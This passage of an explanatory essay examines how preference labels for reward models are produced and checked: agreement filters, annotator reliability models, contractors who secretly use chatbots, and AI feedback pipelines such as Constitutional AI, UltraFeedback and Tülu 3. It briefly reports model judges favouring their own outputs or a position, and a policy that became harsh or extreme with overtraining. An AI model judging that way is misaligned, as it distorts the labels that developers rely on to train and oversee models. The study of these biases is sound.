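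Huang and colleagues kept a pair only if the student's choice matched the automatic preference, which left 1,331 pairs. People spent 560 hours on verification, or about 25 minutes per pair kept. DreamRealm's annotators spent seven seconds per sample. The tasks are very different, but both count as human review of a proposed label, so readers can learn little from that term alone about how closely a label was checked.

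### What agreement leaves out

Keeping only the pairs on which a person and a model agree makes the labels more accurate. Let $h$ be the probability that the person chooses correctly. If the person's mistakes are independent of the model's, the accuracy of the surviving labels is

$$\frac{ah}{ah + (1-a)(1-h)}.$$

If a model is right on 85% of pairs, a person is right on 88%, and their errors are independent, the labels they agree on are right 97.7% of the time. Out of 1,000 pairs, they agree on the right answer for 748 and on the wrong answer for 18. The other 234 pairs, on which they disagree, are discarded.

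On 132 of the missing pairs, the person was right and the model was wrong. An ordinary pre-labelling workflow would let the person correct these labels, but the agreement rule discards the pairs instead, so the person can reject the model's label but not replace it. A reward model trained on the remaining pairs would learn nothing from the cases where the person's judgement was better than the model's.

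The accuracy gain also shrinks if people and models make the same mistakes. Suppose the person is still right 88% of the time overall but agrees with half of the model's wrong choices. The two then agree on the right answer for 805 pairs and on the wrong answer for 75, so the labels that are kept are only 91.5% accurate. For example, both might favour a fluent legal argument that cites the wrong statute, and the rule would keep that pair.

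The rule removes some of the benchmark's most useful tests. LegalRewardBench contains no pair on which the automatic scoring was wrong and a student noticed, though such pairs would best show whether another model shares the scorer's weaknesses. The required gap in scores had already removed many close calls. Reward models will probably do worse on ordinary legal answers than their benchmark scores suggest. However, the rule does not seem to have simply favoured models related to the scorer. Claude Opus 4.7 came first with 86.9%, while the best Gemini model tested, a different one from the scorer, reached 83.0%.

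Huang and colleagues also ran a double-blind check on 5% of the pairs. People agreed with one another 79.2% of the time and with the automatic preference 79.9% of the time. Excluding ties, the figures were 83.9% and 86.1%. Human agreement was highest on writing, at 96.2%, the one category where the verification instructions included the scorer's reasons. This might reflect anchoring, but the sample was small, and good and bad legal documents may be easier to tell apart.

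### Editing the answer instead of the label

Meta's reports on its Llama models describe an older way for people to correct a model's work, which was to rewrite its answers. Meta adopted this method after *Llama 2* (2023), for which annotators wrote example answers by hand and reviewers edited them. Meta stopped after collecting 27,540 examples. Its researchers compared 180 of them with the trained model's outputs, found the model's answers often competitive, and suggested moving more human effort from writing answers to comparing them.

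By the time of *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), models were writing the first drafts of answers for annotators to improve. Annotators compared two answers from different models and rated how strongly they preferred one, from "marginally better" to "significantly better". Meta then encouraged them to improve the preferred answer by editing it directly or by giving the model feedback and asking it to revise. For some prompts this produced a three-way ranking, with the edited answer first, the chosen answer second and the rejected answer last. Meta used these rankings to train its reward model.

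An edit gives the reward model an example of a better answer than either original. A rater who prefers the correct but terse median function could add clearer variable names, and the reward model would learn from a version that is both correct and readable. But editing does not necessarily correct a mistaken choice between the originals. Suppose a rater chooses the tidy function, then discovers the bug while editing and fixes it. The corrected function ranks first, but the buggy one still ranks above the terse one that worked, unless the rater also changes the original choice.

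Like Huang and colleagues, Meta dropped pairs that annotators judged close in quality, training only on those where the annotator had rated the chosen answer "better" or "significantly better". The model wrote some of the edited answers itself, when an annotator asked it to revise its work and gave it feedback.

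## Models that check annotators' work

In automated quality control, a person usually labels first, and then software or a model checks the label or the person who gave it. This reverses the order used in pre-labelling. The term covers several methods, and they miss different problems.

| Check | What raises an alarm | What gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Items with known answers | The annotator gets a planted question wrong | Mistakes on other kinds of question |
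| Agreement statistics | The annotator disagrees with others unusually often | Mistakes that most annotators share |
| Rule checks at submission | The entry breaks a written instruction | A wrong choice that follows the instructions |
| Model reviewers | A model disagrees with the label | Mistakes that the model shares |
| Filters that delete data | A model's score falls on the wrong side of a cut-off | Bad items with good scores |

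An annotator who prefers the buggy median function would pass any rule-based format check, but a planted item built around that bug would catch them.

### Estimating reliability from disagreement

Planted items are the simplest way to grade an annotator, but somebody has to prepare them, and many are needed. An annotator who is right 88% of the time will usually score between 79% and 97% on 50 such items, a range that overlaps heavily with the scores of someone who is right 80% of the time.

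Disagreement between annotators provides more information and requires no known answers. The standard method, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, usually starts by treating the majority vote as the truth and counting how often each annotator matches it. It then re-estimates the answers, giving more weight to annotators who matched more often, and repeats the two steps until the estimates barely change.

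Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply the method to preference labels. For each annotator $j$, it estimates $C^{(j)}_{t,k}$, the probability that the annotator chooses $k$ when the true preference is $t$. If annotator $j$ gave the label $y_j$, the probability that the true preference is $t$ is

$$P(t \mid \text{labels}) = \frac{\pi_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,y_j}}{\sum_{t'} \pi_{t'} \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t',y_j}},$$

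where $\pi_t$ is the overall share of pairs whose true preference is $t$.

Suppose one annotator tests the median functions and is right on 90% of such pairs, while two others skim and are right on 60%. The first chooses Answer B and the other two choose Answer A. If each answer was equally likely to be better before the votes, the product for B is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.144, and the product for A is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.036. Answer B therefore has an 80% chance of being better, even though it lost the vote.

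One of the method's two weak assumptions is that a pair's difficulty doesn't affect an annotator's error rate. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) points out that Dawid and Skene's model, unlike a rival called GLAD, has no term for difficulty. Annotators who receive the hardest pairs can therefore look careless. Huang, Zong and colleagues argue that estimating the answers and the annotators' reliability together protects these annotators, but the formula still gives an annotator the same error rate on easy and hard pairs with the same true answer.

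*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) explains the method's other assumption, that annotators make their mistakes independently once the true answer is fixed. Suppose two of three annotators secretly paste every pair into the same chatbot, which is right 85% of the time. The third works alone and is right 88% of the time. The two chatbot users always agree, so they win every vote and the method gives them perfect scores. If the third annotator's mistakes are unrelated to the chatbot's, that person matches the majority only about 77% of the time, so the most accurate of the three gets the lowest score.

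Planted items with known answers can expose annotators who use chatbots, because those annotators will get some of them wrong. *VGGSounder* (2025), a project to relabel video clips, combines planted items with estimates of each annotator's reliability. It fixed the answers to a trusted set of items and based each annotator's initial reliability estimate on their mistakes on that set.

A model can also serve as an outside reference when human ratings conflict. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) describes two rounds of human ratings for translations from English into Hindi and Thai. The two rounds barely agreed, or agreed less than chance would predict, but Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with one round much more than with the other. The researchers suspected a fault in one of the rounds and suggested using models to flag such cases for investigation. Agreement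 with a model alone can't identify the bad round, because annotators who had secretly used a chatbot would also agree unusually well with a model.

### Checks at the moment of submission

Some checks run while the annotator is still working. *RE-AD* (Malreddy, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Uber AI Solutions, Uber's data-labelling business. A language model splits a client's instructions into individual rules. Ordinary code then checks formatting, such as a message's word count. A small model checks simple rules, such as whether the first message contains a greeting, and a larger one judges subjective rules, such as whether the tone is professional. The annotator typically gets feedback in 2.3 seconds.

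To test the system, the researchers had a language model write conversations that followed 20 rules and then break one rule in each.

| Type of rule | Share of flags that were correct | Share of broken rules caught |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 100% | 100% |
| Simple | 90.8% | 82.4% |
| Subjective | 40.2% | 87.6% |

About six in ten flags for subjective rules were therefore false. Uber shows annotators these flags as suggestions they can ignore, partly because annotators would learn to ignore every flag if too many were false.

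During a month of real work, annotators accepted and fixed 82% of the errors that the system flagged. Malreddy and colleagues count the other 18% as false positives, which assumes that the annotators judged the flags correctly. A hurried annotator might dismiss a correct flag, or accept a false one to avoid an argument. The researchers also note that interface changes and annotators' growing experience may have raised the 82% figure. The annotators were writing conversations, a task where rules can catch many errors, but rules can check far less when annotators choose between two answers.

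Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor, Turing and Labelbox also sell human data to AI developers, but they don't appear to have published comparable measurements. Most of the detail about Scale and Mercor comes from reporters and leaked documents.

### Sending doubtful labels back to people

A model reviewer reads finished labels and flags the ones it predicts are wrong. Suppose annotators produce 10,000 labels and 10% are wrong. The reviewer flags 70% of the 1,000 wrong labels and 15% of the 9,000 right ones, for 700 correct flags and 1,350 false ones. People then recheck 2,050 labels instead of 10,000. About a third of the flags are correct, and if the rechecking is perfect, 300 errors remain and accuracy rises from 90% to 97%. Rechecking 2,050 labels at random would find only about 205 errors.

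In practice, people make mistakes when they recheck labels. If they fix half of the flagged mistakes and wrongly change 2% of the flagged labels that were right, accuracy reaches only 93.2%. That leaves 677 errors, including 300 that the reviewer missed and so nobody rechecked.

A reviewer also becomes less useful as the annotators get better. If only 2% of the labels were wrong, the same reviewer would raise 140 correct flags and 1,470 false ones. Fewer than one flag in eleven would be right, and people who see that many false alarms may stop checking flags carefully.

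*LAMUS* (2026), a collection of sentences from US court decisions, reports a much smaller gain than the example. A GPT model flagged a sentence when its label differed from the annotator's or when it assigned high enough confidence to a different label. The researchers reread each flagged sentence in context and changed the label where they saw fit. The number of mislabelled sentences fell by nearly a fifth, but mistakes are hard to count because many of these sentences could reasonably belong to more than one category.

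Rechecking can change models' scores a lot when the original labels are poor. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) examined two datasets that test whether models can translate sentences into formal logic, and found errors in about 42% of the items it checked. Correcting the answers raised leading models' measured accuracy by 11 to 23 percentage points, because the old labels had marked many correct answers as mistakes. The researchers also built a model-assisted method for directing people to the items most likely to be wrong.

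### Filters that delete data

A developer can also skip the rechecking and delete every label the model flags. In the example, this would take no human time and leave 7,950 labels, 3.8% of them wrong, but it would also discard 1,350 correct labels.

Meta used models to delete training data on a large scale for Llama 4, although it filtered out easy examples rather than wrong ones. According to Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), it used Llama models as judges to tag easy examples, and removed more than half of its supervised fine-tuning data. For Behemoth, a much larger model, it removed 95%. Meta had found that too much imitation training reduced exploration during reinforcement learning, which hurt reasoning, coding and mathematics. During reinforcement learning, Meta repeatedly used the model in training to filter the prompts, keeping only those of medium or high difficulty.

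These filters selected training data and did not check anyone's verdict. An easy example can have a correct label, and a mislabelled one might even look difficult, because a model that answers it correctly will not match the label. In its announcement, Meta did not report how often the judges' tags were right or how much of the deleted data people had written.

### Annotators who use chatbots

Checks on human labels assume that a person produced them. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, were among the first to test that assumption. They paid 44 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to summarise medical abstracts. The researchers trained a detector on older human summaries and ChatGPT summaries. It classed 33% to 46% of the 46 new summaries as machine-written, depending on the confidence threshold.

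The sample was very small, and chatbots can summarise text easily. But a follow-up study of workers on Prolific, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), estimated that around 30% used a language model. Asking workers directly not to use one, and showing them the text as an image they couldn't copy, cut estimated use from 27.6% to 15.9%.

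Commercial training data had the same problem. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises an Inc. magazine investigation into "Bulba Experts", a programme in which Scale AI's contractors helped train Google's models. Internal documents from 2023 and 2024 describe large amounts of spam, including gibberish and "GPT-generated thought processes". Supervisors were advised to check entries with ZeroGPT, a tool that guesses whether a chatbot wrote a text. Scale called the story inaccurate and said that it had removed spam before anything reached customers. The documents do not show how much of the spam Google trained on.

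*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes contractors for OpenAI who read real ChatGPT conversations, summarise what the user wanted, and then rate and critique several answers. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that companies supplying such workers have fired several of them for using AI. One contractor's impression was that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught", but nobody has published a count.

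Mercor, which employed two of Cox's sources, says that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it removes anyone it catches doing so. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) describes how a retail specialist got around these rules. She had to write questions that a model would get wrong, and the time allowed for each fell from eight hours to three and a half. She switched off Insightful, the program Mercor uses to track workers' computer activity, and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to make her question harder for them. She then asked another chatbot whether the result sounded machine-written and, if it did, to make it sound more human.

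### How reliable detection is

Nobody has a dependable way to recognise text written by a chatbot. In 2023, GPTZero, a popular detector, identified only six of ten summaries that Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West had made with ChatGPT. Three years later, according to Cox, internal instructions for the people who review OpenAI contractors' work still forbid them to use GPTZero or any similar tool because "they are not reliable". The reviewers may not use any AI, including Grammarly, so they check for undeclared AI use themselves by looking for repeated words, odd punctuation and suspicious speed. They must not tell contractors which signs gave them away.

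Fast work is a doubtful sign that a crowdworker used a chatbot. In Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues' *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowdworkers reported seeing chatbot use, and 28 of those 44 named unusually fast work as a sign of it. But Xu and Malkin's *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) found no evidence that suspected chatbot users were quicker. They took a median of 607 seconds to finish their survey, compared with 372 for everyone else, although the difference was not statistically significant.

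Xu and Malkin had better results from recording what people copied and pasted. Judging by these records and participants' own admissions, 8% of people on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk used a chatbot in the summer of 2025. The gap matters more than the exact figures, because each group had only about 50 people and there was no way to confirm who had used a chatbot. The task was also a survey about drones, and people may be more or less tempted to use a chatbot for that than for paid rating work.

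Open-ended trick questions also helped identify chatbot users. When asked for the shape of a red ball, suspected chatbot users mostly wrote "sphere" or "spherical", while others wrote "round" or "circle". Asking people to admit using AI worked badly, since every Prolific participant denied it, including those flagged in the records. When Xu and Malkin blocked copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, at least 27.5% of participants still seemed to use a chatbot, and 29.4% gave very poor answers.

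Most of these methods need text, but a preference label may be a single click. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) instead looks for patterns across annotators. The developer gets a chatbot's labels for some of the same items and measures how far annotators agree with one another after accounting for those labels. If two annotators are copying the chatbot, its answers explain all their agreement. Two people who had each tested the median functions would still agree on pairs that the chatbot got wrong. The method detected low-effort cheating in real datasets. It would probably struggle with an annotator who considers a chatbot's opinion before deciding.

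That annotator also shows why "human data" is hard to define. OpenAI let the InstructGPT contractors use a translation service, but reviewers on its recent projects are not allowed to use AI translation. Skywork's annotators had to ask a language model to run code, and the company still counted their labels as human. Doing the same on a Mercor project could get someone dismissed. In practice, "human data" may mean only that a developer paid a person to submit the label.

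Labels made with a chatbot aren't necessarily worse than human ones. In the 2023 follow-up study, summaries that the detector classed as synthetic kept 40.1% of the essential keywords, compared with 31.2% for human summaries. The synthetic summaries were also much more similar to one another. A developer who buys such data pays human rates for model output, and may then use it to check whether models agree with people.

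### When the checker removes honest disagreement

All of these checks can flag an unusual opinion as an error. Suppose both median functions work, and 30% of careful raters prefer the terse one. A reward model fitted to those labels scores the tidy function about 0.85 higher. If a filter that favors the majority's choice deletes half of the minority's labels, the best-fitting gap grows to 1.54, and the reward model predicts that only 18% of raters would choose the terse function. If the filter deletes all of them, widening the gap always lowers the loss, so training pushes the reward model toward near certainty that raters will prefer the tidy function. Keeping only the pairs on which a person and a model agree has the same effect.

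Reliability estimates carry a similar risk, because they assume that each pair has one true preference. A rater with consistent minority tastes will look unreliable, so the method will give their votes less weight on every pair. Velutharambath and colleagues also warn that researchers may penalise workers on weak evidence and lose valid data. Scale AI seems to have done something like this to its contractors. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that the company's spreadsheets marked some people as "cheating" and listed others as "mistakenly banned".

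Defenders of these checks can reply that training without them also misrepresents dissent. Huang, Zong and colleagues point out that common training methods treat a three-to-two vote between two responses exactly like a five-to-nothing vote. Their method gives contested pairs less weight, though never less than half the maximum, and drops pairs it estimates to be ties. The two dissenting votes don't enter the training data as separate preferences, but they lower the model's confidence in the majority's choice.

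Some disagreement also isn't worth preserving. A contractor who has worked for several AI companies told Cox about either choosing answers at random or picking the worst one on purpose. A rater who prefers a median function that returns the wrong number has made a mistake, even if they like its style.

The objection is therefore strongest against automatically deleting flagged labels on subjective questions, where Uber's test found that most flags were false. A developer can instead ask a second person whether each flagged label is defensible, not which answer they would have chosen. This keeps honest minority views in the data, but it takes human time that the filter was meant to save.

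## Preference labels given by a model

AI feedback is a preference label or score that a model gives in place of a person. For example, a model compares the two median functions, and its choice goes straight into the training data. By contrast, a rater who reads a model's critique still makes the choice, and a person still accepts or corrects a pre-label. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the method's statistics, describes AI feedback as replacing the probability that a person prefers an answer with the probability that a model does. The rest of the pipeline can stay the same.

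People still write the principles or scoring guide that the model applies, and they write the prompts or choose the collections that prompts come from. They can also audit the labels by judging a sample themselves, though skipping this audit does not disrupt training.

### From two answers to a soft label

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) describes the labelling procedure in detail. The researchers worked at Google and used PaLM 2, then the company's main family of language models. Their prompt gave the model instructions, sometimes a worked example, and then the two candidate answers. It ended with words such as "Preferred Response=", so that the natural next word was "1" or "2". The researchers then read the probability the model gave to each, which carries more information than the choice alone.

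Suppose the principle is to choose the function that returns the correct median for every list. Answer A, the tidy function with the bug, appears first. The model gives a probability of 0.44 to "1" and 0.36 to "2", and the remaining 0.20 goes to words that aren't valid replies. Dividing the probabilities of "1" and "2" by 0.80 makes them add up to 1. The software then swaps the answers and asks again. With Answer B first, the model gives 0.68 to "1" and 0.12 to "2".

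| Order shown | Probability for Answer A | Probability for Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| A first | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| B first | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.65 |

A single query with Answer A first would have produced the wrong label. The averaged probability is only slightly higher for the function that works. Lee and colleagues kept the averaged probabilities as a soft label, whereas a hard label would record only that Answer B was preferred.

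The reward model's loss needs a small change to accept soft labels. If $q$ is the label's probability for B, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -q \log \sigma(r_B - r_A) - (1-q)\log \sigma(r_A - r_B).$$

The loss is lowest when $\sigma(r_B - r_A)$ equals $q$, so a label of 0.65 trains the reward model toward a score gap of about 0.62. A hard label sets $q$ to 1, and the loss then keeps falling as the gap grows. Hard labels would therefore train the reward model the same way whether the verdict was low-confidence or high-confidence.

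Researchers can also ask the model to explain its reasoning first. Lee and colleagues had PaLM 2 discuss both summaries of a text, added the discussion to the prompt, and then read the probabilities. With a detailed scoring guide, this matched human preferences on 78.0% of summary pairs, compared with 76.1% for a basic prompt without either. The pairs were relatively easy because the researchers had kept only those on which the human annotators were confident. Averaging the results over 16 sampled explanations lowered agreement to between 72.8% and 76.2%.

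### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced the method at Anthropic in *Constitutional AI*. They wanted a model that would decline harmful requests and explain why. In their earlier work, crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies, and the model had learned to say little more than that it couldn't answer. Correcting this with human labels would have meant collecting new ones. The researchers instead wrote 16 short principles, which they could edit to change the model's behaviour. Under one principle, the better response is the one that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give.

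The first stage produced examples for supervised fine-tuning. A model trained only to be helpful answered a prompt designed to provoke a harmful answer, such as a request for help getting into a neighbour's wifi. It then criticised its answer against a randomly chosen principle and rewrote it. The researchers repeated this four times per prompt, drawing a new principle each time, and trained a fresh model on the revisions. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revised answers were generally less harmful. In the largest models, skipping the critique and asking directly for a revision worked nearly as well.

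In the second stage, the newly trained model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and a separate feedback model chose between them under one of the principles. Bai and colleagues used the feedback model's probabilities as soft preference labels. When they asked it to reason first, its explanation usually committed it to one answer, which pushed the probabilities close to 0 or 1, so they clamped these labels to between 0.4 and 0.6. A label of 0.6 corresponds to a score gap of only 0.41 between the two answers, however emphatic the reasoning. Without that limit, the policy learned to give more extreme responses.

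The paper's claim to have used no human labels applies only to harmlessness. The feedback model supplied all 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness, but people supplied all 135,296 for helpfulness. The preference model, Anthropic's term for a reward model, learned from both sets, so about 57% of its labels came from a model. People had also written 42,496 of the harmful prompts, and crowdworkers compared the finished models.

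The researchers still had to judge the results of training with written principles. With too much training, the policy became harsh towards users and padded its replies with phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help. They described their choice of principles as ad hoc and thought that a wider group should develop future ones. Anthropic also still uses human raters. Its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic, 2026) lists preference selection among the tasks of its crowdworkers.

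### Labelling in open pipelines

Constitutional AI covered only harmlessness. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) extended AI feedback to general requests and published the data. For each of 63,967 prompts from six public datasets, four models drawn at random from a pool of 17 each wrote an answer. GPT-4 then scored every answer from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It received all four answers together, along with a written description of each score, and had to give reasons for its scores. The scores yielded 340,025 preference pairs.

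People played a small part in the labelling. The researchers designed the scoring scheme, and three students audited it by comparing 400 pairs of answers. Of those pairs, 100 came from UltraFeedback, about one in every 3,400 in the dataset, and the rest came from test sets. GPT-4 agreed with individual students 59.7% of the time, slightly more often than the students agreed with one another. It agreed with their majority 68.6% of the time. Chance agreement would have been 33%, because ties were allowed.

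That result makes GPT-4 about as typical a rater as any of the students, but its ratings can still be wrong. Cui and colleagues asked an expert to work out the correct answers to the reasoning questions. The expert's tally of wins, ties and losses closely matched the students', while GPT-4 recorded too few ties and too many losses.

The non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) adapted this recipe for Tülu 3. According to *Tulu 3* (2024), GPT-4o scored four answers to each prompt on the same four qualities. The answer with the highest average became the preferred one, and software picked the rejected one at random from those with lower averages. The final sets held 271,409 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 334,302 for the 70-billion-parameter model. The researchers chose the prompts and tested many mixtures of data, but the pipeline had no step for a person to check individual labels.

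Extra preference pairs don't always add information, so counts like these can be misleading. When Ai2 expanded UltraFeedback from 64,000 pairs to 383,000 by recombining answers to the same prompts, the trained model did no better on average, though adding new prompts did help.

Ai2 also checked the labels without human raters, by generating more than 66,000 extra pairs for prompts with constraints that a program could verify, such as a required format. The answer GPT-4o preferred met the constraints in only about 26,000 of these pairs. The labels may still have been correct, since a preferred answer only has to be better than the other answer in its pair. Training on only the verified pairs raised the score for following instructions by one point and slightly lowered the average score, so Ai2 used unverified pairs in the final mix.

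For some pairs, Ai2 used no judge. In 19,890 of the smaller Tülu model's pairs, GPT-4o had rewritten the prompt to relax one constraint, and the answer to the relaxed prompt served as the rejected answer. *Olmo 3* (2025) took a similar approach for all 200,000 pairs for Olmo 3 Think, Ai2's reasoning model. Qwen3 32B wrote every preferred answer and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B wrote every rejected one, on the assumption that the larger model's answer was better. The researchers had fewer open reasoning models than the older recipe required, and they argued that the difference in quality between two answers matters more than the quality of either.

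The assumption was accurate enough to be useful. Training Olmo 3 further to imitate Qwen3 32B's answers made it worse, but training on the contrast between those answers and a smaller model's raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3's score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, from 66.2 to 70.7. Its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 83.9 to 80.6. Some of the labels must also be wrong, because a small model sometimes answers an easy question correctly when a large one doesn't. No person or model compared the answers, so these pairs are synthetic data but not AI feedback. Ai2 did add pairs labelled by a model judge to the data for Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without a long chain of reasoning.

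Later developers can reuse such labels without repeating the work. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes training on the preference pairs that Ai2 had released for its 7-billion-parameter Think model. Instella-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text through only some parts of its network. The pairs made it less accurate at first, but they improved its answers after the developers switched off the mechanisms that spread work evenly across those parts. So a dataset that helped one model can make another worse for reasons unrelated to the labels.

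| Dataset | What decided the label | Pairs | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | An Anthropic model, for harmlessness | 182,831, plus 135,296 with human labels | Wrote the principles and some prompts; labelled helpfulness |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 340,025 | Designed the scoring; audited 100 pairs |
| Tülu 3 (8B) | GPT-4o for most pairs | 271,409 | Chose prompts and tested mixtures |
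| Olmo 3 Think | The larger model always won | 200,000 | Chose prompts and models; tried out the trained versions |
| Instella-MoE | Labels inherited from Ai2 | Ai2's released set | Adjusted the training |

### What a label costs

Lee and colleagues estimated that one AI label cost $0.06 and one human label cost $0.67. The AI estimate covered two GPT-4 queries at 2023 prices, one for each order of the two responses, with about 830 tokens (pieces of words) of input and 61 of explanation. The human estimate used Google Cloud's annotation service rates for reading about 300 words. Neither estimate included setup costs or the cost of training annotators.

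The price gap between human and model labels has since widened. In *Lecture 7* of a course on post-training, Lambert estimates that a human preference costs $1 to $10 or more and that one from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than $0.01. At Lee and colleagues' prices, 300,000 labels would cost $18,000 from a model and $201,000 from people. At Lambert's, they would cost less than $3,000 from a model and at least $300,000 from people.

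These comparisons leave out the cost of audits. If people rechecked one label in a hundred at Lambert's prices, the audit would add one to ten cents to the average cost of each label, more than the AI label itself costs. A developer who chose AI feedback to save money therefore has a reason to keep audits small.

### Biases of model judges

Lambert repeats a rule of thumb that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while synthetic preference data has low noise and high bias. Collecting more labels reduces noise but not bias.

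Position bias is the easiest bias to measure. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order of the two summaries, the largest PaLM 2 model chose the same position both times on 18% of pairs, compared with 21% for a smaller version and 56% for the smallest. In these cases, the largest model nearly always chose the first summary, while the other two nearly always chose the second. Because the direction of the bias varies between models, a developer can't fix it by always marking down the first answer.

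Averaging the two orders removes much of the effect, but it also weakens the label. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, treat each verdict as the sum of a real preference and an order effect:

$$\log\frac{P(B)}{P(A)} = (s_B - s_A) \pm b,$$

where $s_B - s_A$ is the judge's preference for B, and $b$ is added when B comes first and subtracted when it comes second. For the median functions, the left side is 1.73 with Answer B first and −0.20 with it second. The preference is the midpoint, 0.77, which converts to a probability of 0.68 rather than the 0.65 that averaging gave. The difference grows with the bias. If the preference were 1 and the order effect 4, the corrected probability would be 0.73, but plain averaging would give 0.52, almost a tie.

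Cai and colleagues estimate one order effect for each judge from all its comparisons. They collected more than 410,000 verdicts from 21 models, with every pair shown in both orders. The five judges they used to test resistance to order effects included Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral-Small 3.2, so the problem also affects models newer than PaLM 2. Even after correcting for order, the judges' preferences differed from people's, so the researchers adjusted the result using a limited number of human comparisons. A human audit can therefore help correct results as well as report an error rate.

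A simpler rule is to count a pair as a tie if the verdict changes when the responses are swapped. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) used this rule in a check on 150 pairs of responses. The rule avoids false confidence, but it would discard the pair of median functions, even though averaging gives that pair the correct label. A developer who dropped such ties would also have lost more than half of the smallest PaLM 2 model's labels.

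Length bias is harder to correct, because a longer answer is sometimes better. The bias also affects people. Lee and colleagues' human evaluators preferred summaries from a policy trained on AI feedback to those from the supervised baseline 71% of the time, but the policy's summaries were also longer, averaging 164 characters against 132. The researchers fitted a curve relating the length ratio to the chance of winning, and estimated a win rate of 59% for summaries of equal length. The same adjustment can reveal a model judge's bias toward longer answers, although it assumes that the curve captures the relationship correctly.

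Ai2 dealt with length during training. Tülu 3 used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In place of a reward model's score, DPO uses

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

which measures how much more probable the answer $y$ has become since training began. *Tulu 3* divides this by the number of tokens in the answer. Suppose the logarithm has risen by 30 for an answer of 300 tokens and by 15 for one of 100 tokens. Ordinary DPO scores the long answer twice as high, but per token the short one is ahead, by 0.15 to 0.10. This limits how far length can inflate a score. It doesn't change a label that the judge gave to the wrong answer because it was longer.

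A judge may also favour a familiar style. To keep the reward model from treating style as a sign of quality, Cui and colleagues included models of several sizes from the same families, so that answers in similar styles ranged from good to poor. But GPT-4 still assigned the scores, and any bias it had toward a certain style would have affected them.

The most awkward case is a judge's preference for its own output. GPT-4 was one of the 17 models that wrote answers for UltraFeedback. UltraFeedback drew four models for each prompt, so GPT-4 would have graded its own answer on nearly a quarter of the prompts. High marks for those answers wouldn't prove bias, since GPT-4 was probably among the best models in the pool. To show bias, someone other than GPT-4 has to establish that the rival answer is better.

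Lambert cites *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) as evidence that models favour their own output when acting as judges. Anthropic includes a self-preference test in the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

The usual precaution is to choose a judge from a different family than the models that wrote the answers, or to use several judges. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* used the majority verdict of four judges, from the GPT, Claude, GLM and Qwen families. Using several judges reduces the effect of each model's bias toward its own answers, but it can't correct a bias that all of them share. In Ai2's experiments, policies trained on labels from five different judges averaged between 56.6 and 57.3 on its benchmarks. The judges could have been equally good or could have made similar mistakes,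 so the experiments don't settle how common shared biases are.

### When a reward model does the labelling

A developer might train a reward model on human labels, run it on 100,000 new pairs of answers, and record the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the preferred one. The new labels seem human in one sense, because the reward model learned from people's choices, not from a written principle. Bai and colleagues also point out that in ordinary RLHF the reward already comes from a model rather than directly from people. If that alone counted as AI feedback, the term would cover almost everything, including InstructGPT.

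InstructGPT used its reward model's scores only as rewards for the policy. Here, the model's output is a preference label, stored in the same form as a person's choice, and can be used to train another model. The label is AI feedback because no person has compared the two answers.

The conversion can also make mistakes worse. If seven in ten raters miss the bug in the tidy median function and prefer it, a well-fitted reward model gives that function about a 0.7 probability of being preferred. When only the winner is recorded, the buggy function wins every such pair, and a second reward model trained on the new labels learns a near-certain preference for it. Soft labels of 0.7 and 0.3 would preserve the raters' disagreement but wouldn't correct the majority's mistake. A model that applies a principle about correctness has a chance of finding the bug.

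Whether a person compared the two answers is a more useful test of a preference label than whether the label can be traced back to people, because nearly every model judge has learned from human judgements. When Anthropic had its feedback model reason before choosing, for example, it used a model already trained with RLHF to be helpful. A developer could truthfully describe 100,000 new labels as derived from human preferences even if nobody had read any of the pairs.

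## Criteria written in advance and applied by a model

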